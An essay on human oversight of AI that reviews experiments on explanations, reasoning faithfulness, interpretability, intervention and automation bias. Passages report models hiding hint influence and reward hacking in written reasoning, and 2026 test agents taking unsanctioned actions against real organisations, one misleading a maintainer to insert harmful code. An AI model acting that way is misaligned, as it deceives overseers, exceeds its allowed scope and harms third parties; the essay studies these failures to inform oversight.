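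Explanations had a much clearer effect on how people felt. Participants rated the quality of Theta's justifications almost the same when its answers were wrong (5.51 out of 7) as when they were right (5.52). The fact-checkers found explanations more helpful than a bare restatement of the verdict, but they also looked at less of the evidence. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% of participants opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which showed people flawed chains of reasoning, found that higher trust in the model was associated with less detection of its errors.

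When participants found the written reasoning for the exam problems helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This doesn't prove that the feeling of understanding caused the errors, because the reasoning may have been less convincing when the answer was wrong. But it suggests that reviewers who rely on that feeling may judge answers less accurately.

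### Records of what an agent did

Some language models now work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by browsing the web, running code and handling files. The usual way to explain their work is to display a record of the steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can check such a record in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies with twelve participants each.

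One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could read the agent's plan, actions and screenshots, and could correct it as it worked, but ten of the twelve attempts still ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only about 0.18 of a standard deviation, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. People who missed an error with the new display were considerably more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old display. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

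Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but a slightly larger experiment also found overconfidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked with a programming agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed a defect, and some misread the evidence of a defect when they had it. The experiment did not vary the explanations, so it shows how hard checking is but not how much a good explanation would help.

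### Doctors and a biased model

The best-known medical trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without the model's help, they were right 73% of the time. Seeing its predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points if they also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

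For some cases, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. Its predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the explanations had exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

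This result casts doubt on Buijsman's claim that people can recognise a bad reason when they see one, because the clinicians had the bad reason in front of them and mostly did not act on it. However, it was presented as a coloured patch over the patient's bones, not as the sentence "the model diagnosed pneumonia because she is old". To object, a clinician had to notice the patch, work out that bone density was a proxy for age, and realise that the model was giving age far too much weight. The trial is therefore strong evidence against image highlights, but weaker evidence against reasons given in words.

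Highlights may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlights brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement over predictions alone.

### Is the explanation true?

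Whether an explanation correctly describes how the system decided is a separate question from what people do with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect the computation that produced the output, from plausible ones, which seem coherent and understandable to people. An explanation can also be useful, meaning that it helps someone make a better decision.

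The bank's tool might report that an applicant's debts counted against him. His debts are high, so the reviewer finds this convincing. But if the model would have refused him for his postcode even with no debts, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. That is worse than no explanation, because it gives her a respectable reason for a decision that was improperly based on his postcode.

Several explanations in the experiments above were never meant to be faithful. Kim and her colleagues obtained Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. In the study of exam problems, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for R1's answers afterwards. Participants still rated those arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the reasoning R1 wrote while working out the answer.

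Even a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned that influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

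The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a scoring flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks this appeared in its written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These rates were measured on models from early 2025 and cover only one kind of influence. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued later that year that when a model can't solve a problem without written steps, it has to do the necessary computation in those steps, which makes it much harder to hide the reasoning that matters. This offers some reassurance about long mathematical or programming tasks but little about lending, because a model can mark down an applicant for their postcode without any written working.

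OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users what appears to be a summary of a model's reasoning, so users have to trust the summary as well. Researchers also measure faithfulness in several ways that may be unreliable, which is why part of Sun's thesis is a framework for testing those measures.

### What interpretability can show

Interpretability research tries to avoid the problem by examining a model's internal workings instead of asking the model to explain them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at individual answers. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal representation of Texas that led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence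 than a highlight or a written rationale, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the answer change.

The same methods can expose an unfaithful explanation. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one.

So interpretability can sometimes establish part of the reason for a single output, but in this work it could not yet do so on demand. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short prompts, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed hours to make sense of the result for a few dozen words. The method also examined a simplified substitute for the model, which may differ from the original in ways that matter. An engineer investigating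 a suspicious pattern of refusals could work within these limits, but the method is too slow and unreliable for a reviewer who has to finish four hundred files in a morning.

### Would a true explanation be enough?

Defenders of the understanding-based account can reply, as Buijsman does, that the failure of bad explanations does not show that good ones would fail. This reply has some force against the experiments with language models, where the explanations people read often justified the answer without giving the model's actual reasons for it.

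An older series of experiments tests the reply more strictly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, a formula that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added up the results. Some participants saw the whole formula, and others saw only its output. The formula was the model itself, so as an explanation it could not be unfaithful.

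The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw a formula with only two features were better at predicting the model's prices, so in one measurable sense they understood it. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of a formula with eight features. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices, and got the same result.

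The researchers suspected that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. These experiments are good evidence that a faithful explanation can fail to help people catch a mistake, and can even hinder them. They are weaker evidence about professionals, because the participants were online workers who were paid a flat fee and had no stake in the price, and the three-bathroom apartment was invented.

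### When explanations did help

Explanations sometimes help people reject wrong outputs. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers the most convincing account of when. People weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves. In most earlier experiments, both took real effort, so people gained little by checking and tended to accept the answer. The 2022 study had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that explained its answer by highlighting a path. Solving a large maze is slow, but checking whether a highlighted path hits a wall is quick. When the maze was hard and the explanation easy to check, explanations reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted.

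Theta's mistakes fit this account. Three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Anyone can catch that mistake by dividing one number by the other, without knowing how Theta works. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

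Explanations have also helped some professionals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' scores on a measure that combined accepting correct recommendations with rejecting incorrect ones. Doing more of either could raise the score, so this result does not show whether the clinicians caught more mistakes.

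Much of what helped people catch mistakes was evidence about the answer rather than an account of how the system reached it. Theta's sources and the arguments against an exam answer were both evidence of this kind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), another fact-checking study, found that people relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict together. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. For tasks like these, it seems better to spend money on making answers easy to check than on making the system explain itself.

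A person may still need an explanation in order to control a decision, since the experiments tested only whether having one is enough. But the results undermine the hope that providing explanations will give people control. Giving a bank's reviewer an explanation tool does not by itself give her control, and if the tool makes her confident and less inclined to open the file, she may have less control than before. The bank would have to test whether she reverses more wrong refusals with the tool than without it.

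That test would be difficult to run, for reasons that also limit the existing evidence. In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer and counted how often people reached it. The bank doesn't know the right answer for the applicants it refused, and counting right answers would not detect discrimination. The understanding-based account is strongest in these cases. To test it in them, researchers would have to build forbidden considerations into a model, give reviewers faithful explanations in plain words, and count how many of the decisions affected by those considerations the reviewers stopped. The trial with the biased medical model came closest to this, but its explanations were pictures.

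## What does it take to be able to intervene?

The bank's reviewer might not know why the model refused an applicant but still be able to give him the loan. On the intervention-based account, control consists in abilities like this one. Dennett defines control as the ability to drive a system into whichever of its normal states one wants.

Causing something is not enough to meet this definition. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates the difference with remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but can't steer it after firing it, whereas the pilot of a remote-controlled aircraft can correct its course until it lands.

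The definition also concerns what a person could do, whether or not she does it. A reviewer who lets every refusal stand may control all of them, because she agrees with the model's decisions and could reverse any she thought wrong, or she may control none, because the bank's software would discard her corrections. Her record would look the same in both cases, so the bank would have to test what happens when she objects.

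The philosophers of free will John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the power to bring about an alternative "regulative control". They distinguish it from "guidance control", which depends on whether the process behind an action responds to reasons. One of Fischer's examples is a driving-school car with dual controls. The learner steers the car to the right, but if she had tried to go left, the instructor would have taken over and turned right anyway, so she guides the car without having regulative control of it. The instructor has regulative control even during a drive without touching the controls, and an overseer of an AI system is meant to be in the same position.

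Under Dennett's definition, control requires more than a single alternative. A stop button gives a person only one other state, "off". A reviewer who can only send a loan refusal back for reprocessing can delay the refusal but can't grant the loan.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that control involves setting goals as well as achieving them, so choosing what to do matters as much as being able to do it. A reviewer who could reverse any refusal but has come to want whatever the model recommends would have only partial control.

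### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an overseer needs to intervene well. It assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risks. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, she knows about both the risk and the action, she is able to carry the action out, and she wants to avert the risk. The paper therefore defines an effective overseer as one with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

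Causal power means that an overseer's actions can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot might need a stop button. Someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants might only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report any problems to the supplier. Sterz and her co-authors don't count "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, as causal power. Examples include a broken stop button and the right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default.

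Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see what needs doing and when.

An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any of the actions open to her and follow through. Exhaustion or drugs can take this away, and so can the job itself. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the overseer lacks self-control, however conscientious she is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, therefore recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and some autonomy.

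An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions might use his power to push down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly. Conflicting duties can also do damage, even when the overseer has no malice. A personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness may be able to correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper.

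Sterz and her co-authors also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so on their account an overseer is effective if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. The racist is therefore fully answerable for what he does, although he is useless as a safeguard. An organisation that wants human control only so that somebody is answerable needs only the first three conditions, but one that wants safety needs the fourth as well.

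People's sense of responsibility seems to follow the conditions to some extent, though people can feel less responsible than they are. In an experiment on overseers and a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

Sterz and her co-authors leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory and an admissions office need different amounts. This makes the conditions a good checklist for identifying what an overseer lacks. They are less useful to a bank that wants to know whether its reviewer is good enough, because it can only find that out by measuring her performance.

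### How much she has to know

The second condition does involve some understanding. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer may need to know what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong, how she can influence it, what each intervention would lead to, and which outcome would be best. In some jobs she also needs to know about social norms, because otherwise she might not recognise a harm.

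She needs to know enough to notice that something is wrong and to foresee roughly what her intervention will do, but she doesn't need to know why it went wrong. If she sees a robot's arm swinging towards a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, Sterz and her co-authors count this as effective oversight, even though she had no time to think. Like the surgeon with the pause button, she can look for the cause afterwards.

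Several things can help her notice the system's errors. Sterz and her co-authors say only that explanations could "arguably" help, and the experiments on explanations support about that much. Expertise in the task also helps. An experienced doctor, for example, is more likely to recognise a wrong diagnosis. It also helps to train people on the system's errors before they have to catch them in real use. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of effective oversight of AI agents, the first of which is adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do.

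This modest requirement breaks down when the fault lies in the reason for a decision, as it does with discrimination, because the reviewer can't notice the fault without knowing the reason. Somebody else at the bank might still notice from the statistics that the model refuses one ethnic group unusually often. That person could suspend the model without knowing the reason for any single refusal, but couldn't yet say which applicants deserved a loan.

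### Approving, vetoing, halting and setting limits

A person can intervene before, during or after an AI system's actions. She can set limits before the system starts, approve each act before it happens, veto an act that will otherwise go ahead, or halt the system while it is acting. Sometimes she can also reverse the result.

Approval and veto differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the bank needs her approval for every refusal and she is ill, the applicants wait. If she only has a veto, the refusals go out. Requiring approval therefore stops refusals from going out in her absence, but she can still get bored and approve every one without looking.

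A veto also requires enough time between the warning and the act. A few seconds may be too short for the operator to find out what is going on, and if she has only a split second to override, she may not even be able to press the button.

To halt a system safely, an operator needs a safe state to halt it in. A stationary robot arm is usually harmless, but switching off a driving system at motorway speed is dangerous unless somebody takes the wheel. Engineers therefore sometimes build in an emergency procedure that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Halting a system also does not undo what it has already done.

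Software agents can combine these forms. Anthropic lets users decide which actions its agents may always take and which need approval, so an agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before it sends an invitation. When a task takes dozens of actions, users tire of the repeated requests and sometimes stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, therefore has a mode in which the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan at the start and can still interrupt while the agent carries it out.

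More power to intervene doesn't always produce better decisions. Sterz and her co-authors describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system accepts it automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when people had to choose from the set than when they could choose any answer.

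### Control without anyone watching

Limits set beforehand are the hardest case for the intervention-based account, because the person who sets them may be unable to intervene once the system is running. A weapon that searches for targets after its operator has lost contact with it looks more like the gunner's shell than the remote-controlled aircraft. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* that people can still have meaningful control over such a weapon.

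Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules that the weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks that meaningful control requires a person in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can restrict it in three ways:

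- Its hardware can limit what it is able to do. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that switches itself off after an hour won't attack anything the next day.
- She can choose the place and time. She might keep it away from building sites, or use it at night, when the farmers are at home but the enemy's tanks are still in the field.
- She can set the conditions for an attack. She might require several sensors to agree, raise the level of confidence that the weapon needs, or load a list of markings that it must never strike.

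Each restriction on an autonomous weapon rules out some of the results its user doesn't want. Wood thinks that with enough restrictions, the weapon extends her will even when nobody is watching it. But she has to know its limitations well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. He assumes the weapon does not keep learning after its release, since further learning would undermine her knowledge of it.

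Campaigners want a human decision much closer to the moment of attack. Wood quotes Human Rights Watch as saying people "should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations", which was also Article 36's original demand. He calls this a ban in disguise. It would rule out missile defences that must act faster than a person can, and arguably also any munition that splits into several warheads with separate targets. He adds that in the law of war, an "attack" can mean a larger operation, not just a single strike.

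This reply shows that the demand excludes a lot, but a campaigner could accept that, or make an exception for weapons that only shoot down missiles. The worry behind the demand also doesn't depend on how lawyers count attacks. The commander's limits rest on facts she checked when she set them, and if a farmer later decides to bring in his harvest at night, nobody can call the weapon off.

Wood answers that things can change even while a bullet is in the air. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemies knows that a civilian might be inside, and he still controls the grenade. But a bullet is in the air for about a second, while an autonomous weapon could search an area for hours. Wood expects that more extensive precautions will be needed as the time and distance between release and strike grow. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long the facts behind a decision can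 be relied on to stay true, and it is easier to defend letting a weapon search an empty desert for an hour than letting it search farmland for a week.

The two sides also want control for different reasons. Wood holds that people control their weapons but never fully control outcomes. On his view, even a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun and is using it with gross negligence. This explains well why the man is to blame, but it is much less useful to people who want human control to prevent wrongful deaths, or who think a person should decide on each death.

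Wood also thinks that somebody who approves every strike can have less control than somebody who sets limits for an autonomous weapon and then leaves it to operate. Armies increasingly use software that recommends targets to human analysts. If the analysts simply defer to it, Wood says, they have offloaded their will to the machine, even though they formally make every decision. The commander of an autonomous weapon, by contrast, has to think about targets, bystanders and limits before she releases it.

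This comparison is uneven because it sets a careful commander against careless analysts. A commander can accept the manufacturer's default settings as thoughtlessly as an analyst accepts a recommendation. Wood also concedes that design and training affect whether an analyst keeps using her own judgement. But he is right that a person doesn't gain control just because her decision comes last.

### The overseer's arithmetic

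To stop a bad decision, an overseer has to notice it, judge it correctly and act in time, and she will fail in some cases at each step. Suppose a model makes 100 wrong decisions. The overseer notices something odd about 60 of them, judges 80% of those correctly, which is 48, and can act in time on half of the 48. She stops 24 wrong decisions, and the other 76 go through.

She will also overrule some decisions that were right. If she does this to 1% of the 9,900 right decisions, she spoils 99 of them. There are now 175 wrong decisions instead of 100, and four out of five of her interventions have made things worse. The organisation might still want her to review decisions, but only if letting a wrong decision through does more than about four times as much damage as spoiling a good one.

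| Arrangement | Wrong decisions stopped | Right decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 24 | 99 |
| She notices every wrong decision | 40 | 99 |
| She can always act in time | 48 | 99 |
| She sees only 1,000 selected cases, which include 80 of the wrong ones | 19 | 9 |

Because the rates multiply, the organisation gains most by improving the weakest step. Here the weakest step is time, so a two-day delay before refusals go out would do more good than a better screen. The last row assumes that she performs at the same rates on the selected cases. She stops slightly fewer wrong decisions, but she overturns far fewer correct ones and now does more good than harm. Sterz and her co-authors recommend this kind of preselection, such as a tool that sets aside job applicants the system has obviously treated fairly. Preselection can only work if the tool doesn't miss the same errors as the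 model.

Improving the model can make the same overseer look worse. If the model makes only 10 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and her rates stay the same, she will stop two or three of the mistakes and spoil about a hundred good decisions. Her rates would probably change, though, because people pay less attention to systems that rarely fail.

### Why attentive people miss failures

An experiment with drivers at Volvo suggests that a person who notices 60% of a system's failures is doing quite well. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), people supervised a highly reliable driving system on a test track. After half an hour, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither these nor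 explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes.

The drivers had brakes, a steering wheel and a clear view, but the researchers concluded that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act, presumably because the car had dealt with everything else for half an hour. To intervene, a person has to see the hazard and also realise that the system won't handle it. A test track may exaggerate the problem, because people don't expect to come to harm in an experiment.

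Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence points against it. Psychologists say people use the output as a "heuristic replacement" for looking carefully themselves. Sterz and her co-authors explain that the bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because people can then rationally direct their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, people can develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

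The order in which people receive information also matters. A judge who first sees a defendant's high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it. One remedy is to show her the score only after she has formed her own view. Another is to make her think about the case for some time before she decides, which seems to help somewhat, although people like the system less.

Making overseers accountable can have either effect. Someone who may have to justify her decisions has a reason to pay attention. But if she must file a report every time she overrides the system and never when she agrees with it, she may let a doubtful output stand. People can also trust a system too little and overrule it when it is right, as the overseer in the example did 99 times.

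*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest meta-analysis of how people and AI perform together, covers 106 experiments. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

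We would expect this if people can't reliably tell which of the machine's outputs are wrong. It's a serious problem for a bank that employs a reviewer to make its lending more accurate. It is weaker evidence about someone whose job is to prevent a rare disaster, because average performance on ordinary tasks barely reflects whether she would prevent one.

Governments nevertheless rely heavily on human oversight. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Sterz and her co-authors report that he found calls to limit fully automated decisions and an emphasis on human discretion. He objected that there was little evidence that people could oversee these systems effectively, and that an ineffective overseer may make a poor system look legitimate. He therefore wanted institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it.

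Green's survey covers what policies require and doesn't measure how well overseers perform. Sterz and her co-authors cite studies in which operators did catch a system's errors, and call the research overall mixed. But Green's proposal doesn't depend on overseers usually failing, because an institution that can't tell whether its overseers succeed has a good reason to test them first.

### How people supervise coding agents

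Much of this evidence comes from experiments, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies ordinary work, using millions of interactions with its agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

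Anthropic's interpretation is that as people gain experience, they stop approving each action and start watching for trouble. The company therefore argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which it expects would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its view, overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters.

The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical, interpreting the same figures to mean that experienced users grant the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The figures are compatible with both readings. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't measure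 what share of harmful actions users stopped, so it can't show whether they are supervising well.

Other results suggest that people supervise agents less as the work gets harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a human when they didn't.

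Two things make this less worrying. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, so people could often correct a mistake later. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. These pauses let the user make a decision without having to notice the problem herself. But Anthropic admits that the agent may not pause at the right moments, and a user who depends on these pauses has control only when the agent stops to ask.

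The study is also about software, where people can run the code and see whether it works. A loan reviewer has no such test.

### Who noticed, and when

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents acted against real organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. The incidents show how late people can discover that they need to intervene. Anthropic found three of them by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). By then it was too late to halt them. In one case the model concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself, although later than Anthropic would have liked. That limited the damage, but it was not human control.

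The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience that July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour. The most serious sequence had lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). AISI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it had causal power without epistemic access, because for up to three days nobody there knew there was anything to stop.

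The maintainer of a public software project, not AISI's staff, stopped the worst act. An agent tried to add harmful code to the project, which required the maintainer's approval. The agent tried to mislead the maintainer, who noticed that something was wrong with the code and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The maintainer needed only to recognise bad code and to have a decision that the agent could not bypass, not to understand the model or why it had produced the code. This is the best recent example of someone intervening successfully without an explanation, but it is a single success by one attentive person. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, "resting on human vigilance". The incident also exposes the assumption in the overseer's arithmetic that she notices a fixed share of errors. An agent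 that tries to mislead her can lower that share.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately switched off some of the models' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt suggested that the task was impossible within its intended scope. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. It now plans to monitor tests while they run, so that staff or software can block an action before it takes effect.

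The limits AISI had set beforehand worked only in part. It had isolated the agents from its other systems, and none of them tried to break out. But it had also given them open internet access so they could download tools, and it did not anticipate that they would use this to target real people. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as newer models became more capable. By Wood's standard, it had lost control before anyone needed to press a stop button, because its staff could no longer foresee what the agents would do within those limits.

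## Is a system under control if it responds to human reasons?

On the value-based account, AISI lost control of its agents when their behaviour stopped depending on what its staff wanted, whether or not anyone could have halted them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive the account's two conditions, tracking and tracing, from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility.

### Guidance control

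They start from Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, which the learner in the driving-school car has even though the instructor would have overridden her. Fischer and Ravizza think that moral responsibility requires this kind of control. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that led to the action responds moderately well to reasons and is her own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees somebody in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He accepts that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes this so difficult that he can't, so he isn't responsible in the way that a lazy neighbour would be. Powerful drugs, brain lesions and addiction can have a similar effect. Imagining other circumstances only helps to establish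 what the actual mechanism is like, so the person doesn't need the power to bring those circumstances about.

The mechanism is her own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do that, she must recognize, on the basis of evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for relying on the coin, so she can't blame it afterwards. But a victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well and still not be responsible, because the reasons are somebody else's.

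Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to machines. Some philosophers argue that human decision-making takes place partly outside the head, in tools and surroundings. If so, a bank's lending model can be part of the mechanism through which the bank's staff make decisions, and Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions can apply to the staff and the model together. In this extended form, the first condition is called tracking and the second tracing.

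This step is easier for compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Some of their opponents believe that responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes. Because machines lack that power, these opponents have more reason to think that responsibility for a decision disappears when people delegate it to a machine.

### Tracking, and the snow behind the wolf

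The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. She makes coffee, comes back, sees Federer win match point and turns off the television. But rain had stopped play while she was in the kitchen, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer won. Play later resumes, and Federer wins this year's final too. Her belief that he is this year's champion is true, and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know it.

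Nozick's explanation is that her belief didn't track the truth. To know something, a person must have a true belief that also meets two conditions:

1. If it were false, she would not believe it.
2. If it were true, she would believe it.

The viewer fails the first, because she would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost.

The same conditions can apply to an instrument. If a commander uses a system to find out whether there are children at a target, it should report children if there are any and not otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require the system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons, and to change its behaviour when those reasons change. A weapon that correctly detected children but fired anyway would track the facts without responding to those reasons.

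Their clearest example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures without a mistake. However, most of the wolves in its training photographs had snow behind them and the huskies did not, so the program had learned to detect snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the difference between the animals, it would have to classify both correctly against many backgrounds, including ones that were not in its training photographs.

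So a system can have a perfect record and still fail to track human reasons. A lending model might refuse mostly people who can't repay because it has learned which streets they tend to live in. Its fault might go unnoticed until it refused a wealthy pensioner who had moved to one of those streets. The pneumonia network had a similar fault, since it was right about asthmatic patients only while hospitals gave them extra care.

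A system does not have to track human reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that systems based on probabilities can qualify, and suggest setting a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. People can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control on a road with a separate lane for them.

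The condition also requires a system to track human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", so somebody must be able to show that it does. Checking this for the animal classifier means testing it with a husky in the snow, but a tester who doesn't think of snow might try many breeds, angles and kinds of lighting and never find the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not set out a method of verification. Their account does not require anyone to understand how the system reaches each output, but some understanding of what it has learned may be the only way to know which tests to run.

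### Tracing, and what somebody has to know

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone. He is still responsible, because his incapacity traces back to his earlier choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

With machines, the trail can lead to many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system meets both of these conditions:

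- She understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of how the system affects the world and the role she occupies.

Neither condition mentions the reasons for a particular output. Suppose a manager at the bank knows that the model is reliable for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones, knows what a wrong refusal can do to a family, and accepts that people may blame her for it. She needs to know the model's capabilities, but she could satisfy both conditions without seeing an explanation of any refusal.

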